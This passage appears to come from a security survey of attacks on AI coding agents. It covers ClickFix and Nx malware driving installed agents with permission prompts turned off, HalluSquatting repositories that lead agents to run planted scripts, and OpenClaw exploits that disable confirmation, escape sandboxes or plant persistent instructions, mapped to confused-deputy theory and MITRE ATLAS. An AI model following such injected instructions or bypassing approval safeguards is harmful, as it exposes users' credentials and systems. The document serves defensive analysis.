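Microsoft reported another real campaign of this kind in December 2026. *ClickFix campaign targets crypto users with AI coding agent* (Patil and Robielos, 2026) describes attackers who installed a malicious browser extension on cryptocurrency users' computers and also abused a legitimate coding agent to steal data. ClickFix is a trick that persuades people to run a malicious command themselves, often by presenting it as the fix for a fault or as a test that they are human. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) reports campaigns aimed at thousands of devices every day. The victim sees the command that lets the attacker in but believes it is harmless, and the operating system treats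 it like any other command from the account's owner.

Malware can call a legitimate agent that the victim has already installed and logged in to, which gives the attacker whatever that agent can reach. If the malware brings its own copy of an agent instead, that agent has only the access that the malware already had. The unauthorised Cline release installed an agent this way, though Cline found no sign that the attacker used it. The difference also affects detection, because a security team might notice a coding agent appearing on the computer of someone who does not write code, whereas one more session on a developer's laptop would not stand out.

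### Names the agent guesses wrong

Developers often ask an agent to download a project by name alone. A GitHub address also includes the owner's name, which may not resemble the project's, so the agent has to look it up or guess. If it guesses wrong and an attacker has registered the guessed name, the agent downloads the attacker's files. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "HalluSquatting" because the attacker occupies a name that models hallucinate.

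The researchers first tested the models alone, without a harness or web search. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model and project. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9 per cent of answers for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4 per cent for ten projects from 2025 that were then popular on GitHub. This is probably because most of the newer projects appeared too late to be in the models' training data.

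Many of these errors are useless to an attacker because the wrong owner's name is already taken. But in 27 per cent of answers about the newer projects, the models gave an owner's name that anyone could have registered. Often they had repeated the project's name as the owner's, so an attacker could predict some of the wrong names without querying a model.

An agent nearly always gets a project's address right if it searches the web first. In tests with the command-line version of Cursor, a coding assistant, 93.4 per cent of addresses were correct when the agent searched and 0.9 per cent when it did not. Whether it searched depended on both the model and the wording of the request. When told directly to clone a project (download a full copy), Gemini and GPT models usually searched, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for a command that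 would clone the project.

They then tried the complete attack 20 times on each of six coding assistants. The target was librepods, a project for using Apple's AirPods with other companies' devices. Most of the models wrongly gave its owner's name as "librepods", so the researchers registered that name and published a repository under it. The repository contained a script that imitated the theft of stored keys and a file with instructions for agents to run it.

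| Assistant | Model | Downloaded the planted repository | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The overall success rate therefore ranged from 20 to 65 per cent. The assistants used different models, so the table does not show which harness is safest. Some attacks failed even after the assistant had downloaded the planted repository. Cursor CLI downloaded it in 17 trials but ran the script in only six.

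These rates are probably higher than an attacker could generally expect. On average across the models, more than half of the answers for librepods gave the same wrong name. For the ten newer projects in the first test, registering the single best name would have caught between 9 and 35 per cent of the wrong answers. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, and an agent that always searches would rarely make the mistake. But an attacker could register names for many projects at little cost. Spira and colleagues also asked OpenClaw and two similar assistants to install skills, and their attacks succeeded in 40 to 100 per cent of trials.

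After an agent opens the planted repository, the attack is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The earlier stage is unusual because the agent makes its mistake before it reads anything hostile. The attacker never contacts or chooses the victim. The user asked for a real project and sees a download with the right name.

### The routes compared

Start-up hooks and browser extensions have separate rows here because they require very different access.

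| Where the instruction enters | What the attacker needed | What the attacker changed | Whose credentials | What the user saw | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | A GitHub account (Cline) or a public Sentry key (agentjacking) | The session's context | Cline's, including its npm token; the developer's in agentjacking | An unwanted program after an update (Cline); an agent apparently fixing a bug (agentjacking) | Cline: real theft, with injection the likely entry. Agentjacking: demonstration |
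| Instruction files | A way to put a file where the agent will load it | Lasting state | The user's | An extra text file or new lines in an old one, if they looked | AGENTS.md file and worm: real. Delivery by website: demonstration |
| Start-up hooks | Code running as the user | Lasting state | The user's | A normal session | Real |
| Browser extensions | An extension in the victim's browser | The vendor's page as the browser shows it, or the messages sent to the agent | The user's logged-in sessions | An extension they had chosen to install | Demonstrations |
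| Direct call by malware | Code running as the user | Nothing in the agent | The user's, including the agent's own login | Often nothing; with ClickFix, a command they ran themselves | Real |
| A wrongly guessed name | An account registered under that name | The session's context | The user's | A download with the right project name | Demonstration |

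## Delegated authority and the confused deputy problem

An AI agent is useful because of its delegated authority, the permissions a person or organisation lets it exercise on their behalf. Many attacks get an agent to use that authority for someone who does not have it. Computer scientists call a program misused this way a confused deputy. The term is decades older than AI agents, and researchers who apply it to agents disagree about which attacks it covers.

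### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare rented out time on shared computers and let its users run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the programmers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

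Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write. The output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users sometimes had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the programmers gave the compiler permission over SYSX. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a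 file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own permission over SYSX, with no way to specify which one to use. The programmers tried adding a system call that let a program choose between the two. But some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also required authority.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and authorises whoever holds it to use that resource. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

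### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as writing, and r is a resource, such as the billing file. Priv(U) is the set of privileges held by a user U, and Priv(D) is the set held by a deputy D. The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". A confused deputy occurs when:

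1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

Taken literally, these conditions cover too much. For example, a payment service moves money between banks at a shopper's request, which the shopper could not do directly. Gallo therefore also considers what a requester is entitled to cause. Each request carries an authority context, C₀, which is the part of Priv(U) that user U has chosen to use, including actions that U is allowed to have others perform. A deputy is confused when a request leads it to act on a target named in that request even though (o, r) ∉ C₀. The payment service is not confused, because the shopper was entitled to cause the payment. A compiler that writes its own statistics is not confused either, because the compiler initiates that action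 itself.

This refinement matters for agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document, d, that contains hidden instructions to delete some files. The user probably has the right to delete those files, so the first condition fails. But the user asked only for a summary, so C₀ = {(summarise, d)}, and the deletion falls outside it.

The same verdict follows if U is whoever wrote the hidden text and the text counts as their request. The flaw in Cline's issue-sorting workflow fits this version well, because the agent could run commands on the project's systems and the stranger who wrote the issue title could not.

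Capabilities are harder to apply to agents than to a compiler. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) credits them with solving the single-call version of the problem, but notes that a program in a longer chain of steps may hold several unrelated kinds of authority at once. Most installed agents do, and they also receive file names, addresses and account numbers as text, much as the compiler did.

### Competing definitions for agents

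*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the confused deputy much as Hardy did. An authenticated user asks an agent for something that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. Let R be the system's set of permitted pairs, so that (s₁, s₂) ∈ R means that s₁ may access or influence s₂. A confused deputy occurs when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent accesses the target for that user. In the paper's example, an employee asks a company agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent needs access for its administrative work.

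Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, use the term for a different attack, in which injected content leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. The person using the agent has done nothing wrong. Siu and colleagues classify this attack separately, as indirect prompt injection.

The two attacks need different defences. Checking the requesting user's permissions before each action would stop the salary request, but not hidden instructions for the agent to forward the user's private email, because the user is allowed to forward it.

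Zhang and colleagues also distinguish confused deputy attacks from what they call tool abuse. In a confused deputy attack, someone manipulates an agent's input to exploit privileges that the attacker lacks. In tool abuse, someone uses harmless tools for a harmful purpose, such as having an agent write and send phishing emails. They call the two "fundamentally distinct", but some of their examples blur the distinction. Their examples of tool abuse include a travel-booking agent with a hidden backdoor that makes it transfer funds to an attacker. The attacker presumably had no access to those funds, so this also looks like an abuse of the agent's privileges.

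### The conditions for a secure action

Siu and colleagues' definition is part of a wider framework for deciding whether an agent's action is secure. They argue that the answer depends on context, because the same command to delete a file could be routine cleanup or sabotage. They write the context at step t as:

Cₜ = (p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ, Eₜ, Sₐᵤₜₕ, G)

Here p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the sequence of actions and results before step t, Mₜ is the agent's memory, and Eₜ is the state of the outside systems the agent works with. Sₐᵤₜₕ is the set of currently authenticated sources, such as users and system processes. The permission graph G consists of all the sources and the permitted pairs, R.

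The framework also needs five functions. The researchers call them oracles, because they specify what each function should return without saying how to build it:

- Hₚ(p) returns o₀, the objective of the user's prompt.
- Hₜᵣ(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) returns 1 if the steps so far serve that objective, and 0 if they do not.
- Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) does the same for a single action, aₜ.
- I identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action. It works from the action, the model, the memory, the prompt and the earlier steps.
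- L(x) returns the sources of an input x.

An action is secure if it meets all four of the following conditions. The examples come from the paper's imaginary cooking assistant.

- Task alignment: o₀ ∈ O and Hₜᵣ(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1. O is the set of objectives the agent is allowed to pursue. The assistant fails this condition if the user asks it to order ingredients and it starts shopping for a frying pan.
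- Action alignment: Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1. The assistant fails if it opens the user's medical records in order to suggest recipes.
- Source authorisation: for every input x that acted as an instruction, and every source s in L(x), either s ∈ Sₐᵤₜₕ or Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1. The second option lets the assistant follow a recipe from a website that nobody has authenticated.
- Data isolation: for every source s of the information being sent and every destination s′, (s, s′) ∈ R. The assistant fails if it tells one user about another's grocery budget.

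As written, the source condition has no effect, because any action that meets the action condition has Hₐ = 1, which also satisfies the source condition. The formula would therefore allow one of the paper's own examples of a violation, in which a recipe page tells the assistant to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues say that doing so serves the user's objective, so Hₐ = 1, but that only the user should choose the card. To match the example, the source condition would need to test separately whether the user had left that choice to the website.

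The paper describes the salary request as a failure of source authorisation, but that condition requires only that the employee be authenticated, and the employee is. The data isolation condition could catch the request if the system traces the database query back to the employee, not just to the agent that composed it.

A bigger practical obstacle is that nobody can yet compute all these functions reliably. Computing I requires working out which text caused a model's action, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem in interpretability. They find some evidence for concentrating on Hₐ in results from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Two defences that they regard as approximating Hₐ cut successful attacks by 86 and 88 per cent, while defences that only mark or restate parts of the input cut them by at most 28 per cent. However, one of the two better defences reduced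 the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent.

The framework is still useful for sorting attacks. Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that every documented attack violated at least one of the four conditions. They do not claim that the conditions are complete, and they leave out chains in which one agent delegates to another.

### When malware makes the request

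Malware that runs under a user's account can normally read the same files as the user. If it has a coding agent search those files, as the Nx malware did, it gains the agent's ability to search and sort but no new authority. In Gallo's definition, U is the malware and (read, file) is already in Priv(U), so the first condition fails and the agent is not a confused deputy.

Suppose the agent is also connected to the victim's work email, and the malware has no login for it. If the malware gets the agent to search the mailbox, all four conditions hold. They also hold if the user has given the agent's application a system permission that the malware lacks, such as access to the camera. In the BragJack demonstrations, for example, a browser extension used AI assistants to reach files it could not open itself.

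Whether malware lacks the agent's authority can depend on where the credential is stored. If malware can read the agent's saved credentials, as Silverfort found with Claude Code on a Mac, it can use the email token without the agent's help, so the agent is no longer a confused deputy in the strict sense. If the agent's vendor keeps the token on its own servers, malware on the laptop has to go through the agent to use it.

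In Siu and colleagues' framework, the harness treats the malware's request as the user's prompt because it arrives through the user's account. The user is allowed to read both the files and the mailbox, so neither case is a confused deputy. If the agent is allowed to accept the request and saves the results where the user is allowed to write, the action can meet all four conditions for being secure, even though malware requested it. The framework assumes that authentication works, but here authentication correctly identifies the account and does not establish who is using it.

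Read literally, the four definitions sort the main cases as follows.

| Case | Gallo | Siu and colleagues | Dantuluri and Sundi | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware has the agent read files that the malware could read itself | No | No | No | No (tool abuse) |
| Malware has the agent search a mailbox that the malware cannot open | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| An employee asks an agent for salaries they may not see | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
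| Hidden text in an email makes the agent forward private files | Yes | No (indirect prompt injection) | Yes | Yes |

Gallo's version seems the most useful for classifying incidents because it depends on whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the agent, which investigators can often establish. If the attacker could have, restricting the agent's permissions would have protected very little. This test does not measure how serious the attack was, since malware can do great damage with the user's own access.

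### From the user to the service

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, which adds steps between a user's request and the service that carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential for the payment service, and the payment goes through.

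The payment service can check that the credential is genuine and covers payments, but it receives no information showing that the user asked for a summary or that a stranger's email prompted the payment. Gallo describes each use of a credential as an event (o, r, ℓ), where ℓ is its lineage, the chain of steps that led to it. A payment that the user requested and one that an email prompted can have the same o and r and differ only in ℓ. A service that checks only whether the credential covers (o, r) must treat them alike.

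Tokens that record whom an agent is acting for would give the service some of this missing information. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing internet standard, provides for them. The first agent exchanges its own token for a new one that records the delegation, instead of passing the original on. The new token would show the payment service that the finance sub-agent was acting for the first agent, which was acting for the user.

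That record would not stop the payment if the new token still covered payments, so the permissions also need to narrow at each step. Gallo writes this rule as Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, where the authority at step i + 1 must be contained in the authority at step i. If the user authorised only reading, no later token in the chain could cover a payment, and the service could refuse the payment. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that Token Exchange fully provides the record but only partly provides the narrowing. They judge that Macaroons and Biscuit, two kinds of token whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, fully provide both.

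Agents often need some authority of their own as well, such as permission to write their own logs. Gallo proves that no system can do all three of the following:

- decide what to allow from the credential alone, ignoring lineage;
- let an agent hold authority of its own alongside the user's;
- rule out confused deputies.

Gallo would give up the first, so that services check the lineage too. Gallo acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence might still treat an injected action as its own task and start a new chain from its own authority. The narrowing rule would then not apply, because nothing connects the new chain to the user's request.

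Narrowing permissions has another limit. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that narrowing them can stop an agent from sending data to a destination outside its task, but cannot by itself prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. For example, an agent that has to email a supplier could include confidential prices in the message. Catching this requires checking what the agent sends as well as where it sends it.

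### What current software provides

In a gap analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi set eight requirements for software used to build agents and checked which ones each product meets by default. They examined three popular frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. They also rated Token Exchange.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token Exchange |
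|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each step's authority to a person | No | Partly | Yes |
| Narrow permissions at each step | No | No | Partly |
| Tie each token to one holder | No | Partly | No |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly | No |
| Revoke authority promptly | No | Partly | No |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No | Partly |
| Decide permissions outside the model | No | Partly | No |

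Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement the most important. If a model decides what it may do, an attacker who controls the model's output controls that decision too. The three frameworks do not claim to provide authorisation, so their ratings mean that developers must add it themselves. The ratings rest on different kinds of evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted stand-in for the model, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. In another table, on what each standard can provide, they rate MCP lower on replacing keys and revoking authority but higher on logging, so those three ratings are uncertain.

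They also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools and checks a narrowed token before every call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the main agent's credential. The broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens and took under three microseconds per decision. These results are promising, but the researchers have not yet tested the broker with a real model or inside any of the four products. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a commercial system based on the same principles.

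Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but by their own definition it can block only some of them. They define a confused deputy as an agent that is authorised to take an action nobody intended, and the broker checks only authorisation. It will therefore allow an attack whose goal lies within the narrowed permissions, as the proof in *DelegateGuard* would predict.

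In a broader comparison based on 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues assess ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. They found the mechanisms weakest at limiting what an agent can learn by combining information. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location and email might infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. No mechanism they reviewed limits this kind of inference according to the user's original task.

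They also found that tracing authority, revoking it and keeping audit records work much better within one organisation than between several. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, reach a similar conclusion about controls in general. A company that runs every agent in a system can impose rules on all of them. When its agents deal with other companies' agents, it depends on shared agreements. There may be nobody to enforce such agreements on the open internet.

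### Audit records and intent

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a log from which an incident can be reconstructed. It should record the instruction that began the task, the chain of delegation, each tool's inputs and outputs, and every decision to allow or refuse a call. It should also link each event to its cause, and the agent should not be able to alter it. Such records seem to be uncommon. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The survey does not support their suggestion that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments, because some of the other organisations may be able to trace actions in most of their environments.

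Even in a complete record, digital signatures can show only that someone with a particular key approved a delegation, not that a person understood and wanted what an agent did several steps later. In the invoice example, a signed chain could truthfully connect the payment to the user without showing that the user wanted to pay anyone. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography will not solve this, and suggest either asking a person to confirm important actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof is difficult when the instruction is an ordinary sentence such as "deal with these invoices".

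Malware can make the record wrong from the first entry. If it starts the agent from the victim's account, the log can record every later step correctly and still attribute it to someone who never made the request. Whether the victim should be legally responsible is a separate question.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes a stronger link between an agent and the person who authorises it. The paper's system, BIND, makes a token by combining a fresh scan of the user's face with the agent's identity and the limits of its task. An identity provider can recover the agent's details from the token only with the matching face data it already holds, and it then logs who gave the approval. In tests on face images, BIND accepted 96 per cent of genuine matches and no false ones. Access to the user's account would not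 be enough for malware to produce a valid token.

The scan would show that the user took part in the approval, but not that they had read what they were approving. It would also interrupt their work, since any sub-agent created during a task would need a new approval. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring scans only for critical tasks. Fewer requests may also lead users to consider each one more carefully, since people who get too many start approving them mechanically, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

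## How MITRE's catalogues record these attacks

Security teams often record attacks using two catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. With either one, an analyst breaks an attack into steps and labels each step rather than the attack as a whole. An analyst can therefore label one step of an incident as prompt injection and the next as ordinary credential theft.

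### Tactics, techniques and maturity labels

ATT&CK is based on observations of real attacks, and MITRE (2026) calls it a common language for defenders. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one step, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Version 20 of ATT&CK's main part, which covers organisations' networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

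The tactics run roughly in the order of an intrusion, but Rees warns in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that attackers skip some and return to others. A technique can also belong to several tactics. Valid Accounts, in which an attacker uses a real account, appears under four because a working login can provide entry, lasting access, extra permissions and cover.

ATLAS has the same structure. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021. The July 2026 data in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contain 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access (gaining some use of a model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on it, for example by training a similar model to practise on). ATLAS also has case studies,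 which describe individual attacks as sequences of techniques.

In autumn 2025, MITRE began giving each ATLAS technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

One real incident is enough for the highest label, so the labels do not show how common a technique is.

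### From attacks on models to attacks through agents

Some of ATLAS's wording still reflects its origins. Its entry for the Persistence tactic says that attackers often keep their foothold by leaving behind poisoned training data or manipulated models. MITRE added most of the attacks through agents in 2025. Early that year, it added techniques for attacking language models that search a company's documents. It also added a case study with Zenity Labs, the research arm of an agent security company, in which an outsider takes control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without breaking into an account. When an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, the attacker's text makes it give a fraudulent answer.

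A larger change followed in the autumn, when MITRE and Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, many of them adapted from Zenity's catalogue. In the same release, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name fits these attacks better because an attacker can misuse a tool without compromising it.

Since then ATLAS has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project involving 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now releases updates monthly.

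ATT&CK has been slower to cover agents. Version 20 added Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, as Rees shows, and both come under the Execution tactic. Before October 2026, an analyst who used only ATT&CK had no technique to classify prompt injection under.

### The main techniques for agents

Six ATLAS techniques matter most for attacks that use a victim's agent.

- **AI Agent Tool Invocation.** The attacker uses their access to an agent to run its tools. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* notes that these may include tools that users cannot reach directly, so the technique covers many confused deputy attacks. It also covers cases where the attacker gains no new authority.
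- **Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.** The attacker gets data out by having the agent use a tool that can write or send, for example to email a file or update a shared document. The tool itself may work exactly as its maker intended.
- **AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting.** The attacker uses the agent to look for credentials in the sources its tools can search. The examples in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* include SharePoint, GitHub, Slack and note-taking programs.
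- **Credentials from AI Agent Configuration.** The attacker reads credentials that the agent's configuration contains for other services. This does not require the agent to do anything. The stored Claude Code tokens that Silverfort examined present a similar risk.
- **Modify AI Agent Configuration.** The attacker changes the agent's settings, perhaps to add hidden instructions or turn off approval prompts. The change lasts beyond one session and affects every agent that shares the settings.
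- **AI Agent Tool Poisoning.** The attacker makes a tool behave differently from what it claims to do. One of MITRE's examples is an email tool that sends the user's message but secretly copies in the attacker.

An earlier version of MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covered benign tools that an attacker compromised after they were already in the agent's environment. Since July 2026, the technique has also included tools that were malicious from the start, and MITRE has divided it into three sub-techniques, based on whether the attacker poisons the description the model reads, the code that runs, or the results the tool returns. If the attacker changes the code, the model does not have to follow any hostile instructions, so training it to resist injection would not help.

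MITRE separates poisoned tools from uncompromised tools that pass on hostile data. In Tenet Security's agentjacking demonstration, Sentry returned a fake error report just as it would return a real one. Under the July definition, this is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. The distinction is useful because replacing the tool would remove a poisoned tool but would do nothing about the fake report.

One malicious tool can still need several labels. The attacker publishes it (Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts), and the victim installs it (AI Supply Chain Compromise) and then invokes it through an agent (Poisoned AI Agent Tool). Spira and colleagues' HalluSquatting attack also has two steps, finding a name that models invent and publishing something under it. ATLAS has had a technique for each of those two steps since March 2025.

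The maturity labels can lag behind events. In the July data, MITRE rates Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation and AI Agent Tool Poisoning as Realized, but Modify AI Agent Configuration only as Demonstrated. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm edits the settings of several coding agents on victims' computers, which seems to meet MITRE's definition of Realized. MITRE rates AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning only as Feasible, even though Tenet tested its attack on widely used agents. A team that defends only against Realized techniques would miss both of these.

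### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's first rapid investigation of an agent focused on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that someone added to a Cline release in February 2026. The report (MITRE, 2026) appeared on 9 February and covers four attacks from the previous two weeks.

- **Exposed control interfaces (25 January).** A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services in the configuration file. By typing requests into the chat, they could also run the agent's skills with full administrator rights inside its container, a partly isolated area of the computer.
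- **A poisoned skill (26 January).** Researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on ClawdHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills. Running it could let an attacker execute code on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited software flaws to make the skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports over 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- **One-click takeover (1 February).** A researcher found that a victim who clicked a malicious link could lose control of their computer within milliseconds. The web page sent requests to the copy of OpenClaw on the victim's machine, changed its settings to turn off user confirmation, and got it to run commands outside its sandbox. The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue is CVE-2026-25253.
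- **Remote control through a web page (3 February).** Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions in a web page and imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The agent ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

Researchers carried out all four attacks, though MITRE describes them as incidents. A copy of the ATLAS data on PromptRiskDB classifies the poisoned skill and the HiddenLayer attack as exercises. But the exposed interfaces were real, and criminals could have found them the same way.

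MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists more than seven and doesn't mark which are new. "Unique" seems too strong, because MITRE says in the same report that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. It probably means they were new to ATLAS. Four techniques in the ATLAS data are dated 30 January 2026, when the investigation was probably under way. One is Escape to Host, which means breaking out of a sandbox or container into the computer that runs it. Another, AI Agent, covers using a victim's agent to receive and carry out an attacker's commands, as in the HiddenLayer attack.

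MITRE concludes that the greatest danger in these systems may come from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy, not from low-level bugs alone. The four cases mostly support this. The poisoned skill and the HiddenLayer page both worked by getting the agent to trust the wrong text, and the exposed interfaces were a configuration problem. But the one-click takeover began with cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web flaw in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another service. Fixing that flaw would have blocked the attack at the start. The agent's design made the consequences much worse, because anyone who could change its settings could also turn off its safeguards.

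Four attacks on a single new product are too few to show how often each kind of weakness matters in agents generally. MITRE also looked for techniques that several of the attacks shared, which Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls "chokepoint techniques". Blocking one should let a defender interrupt more than one kind of attack. The shared techniques included prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. MITRE's report gave no mitigation for configuration changes and listed the matter as still under investigation.

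### The Nx attack step by step

The table below applies both catalogues to the Nx attack. The technique names and numbers are MITRE's, but the choice of technique for each step and the comments in the last column are unofficial.

| Step | ATT&CK technique | ATLAS technique | How well the labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull request title runs commands on GitHub's servers, which leads to the theft of Nx's publishing token | Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) | No AI system involved | Well |
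| The attacker publishes malicious versions of Nx | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | No AI system involved | Well |
| The install script runs | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059); User Execution (T1204) | No AI system involved | T1204 does not fit victims who only opened their editor |
| The script copies environment variables and login tokens | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Well |
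| The script checks which agents are installed | Software Discovery (T1518) | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | ATLAS partly: the script looked for agents, not their settings |
| The script starts an agent with permission prompts off | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) | ATT&CK loosely; ATLAS well |
| The script asks the agent to find sensitive files | Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Arguable: there was no user request to override |
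| The agent searches the computer and writes a list | File and Directory Discovery (T1083) | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Partly. An unofficial label might be "target selection by the victim's agent" |
| The script adds a shutdown command to the terminal's start-up files | Event Triggered Execution (T1546) | No AI system involved | Describes the trigger but not the sabotage |
| The script uploads the stolen data to a public GitHub repository | Exfiltration to Code Repository (T1567.001) | None: the agent did not send the data | ATT&CK well |
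| Attackers use stolen tokens to enter GitHub accounts | Valid Accounts (T1078) | No AI system involved | Well |

ATT&CK covers the conventional steps well, and an analyst could describe most of the damage without ATLAS. The steps that involve an agent are harder to label. MITRE defines *LLM Prompt Injection* broadly, as crafting malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways. The Nx prompts fit that definition, but MITRE adds that such prompts often try to make a model ignore its original instructions, and the Nx agents had no earlier task from the user to ignore. ATLAS also has a technique for writing and refining prompts, *LLM Prompt Crafting*, which fits the attacker's repeated changes to the request over two hours.

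MITRE's Deploy AI Agent technique is the closest match for the distinctive part of the attack. It covers attackers who launch agents in a victim's environment, possibly with excessive permissions and with user interaction disabled. MITRE created it in January 2026, five months after the attack, so an analyst in August 2025 would have had to choose a worse label or none. Counts of the technique in older incident reports would therefore be misleading.

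The label covers both malware that starts the victim's own agent, as in the Nx attack, and malware that brings its own, although only the first kind gains the existing logins of the victim's agent.

Several other ATLAS techniques look right for Nx but do not fit:

- Modify AI Agent Configuration does not fit, because the script turned off permission prompts for one run and left the agent's settings alone.
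- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting is at best a loose fit. The agents listed the locations of local files and did not retrieve credentials from connected services.
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation does not fit, because the script uploaded the files. A company that used this label might respond by monitoring what its agents send out, which would not have caught the upload.
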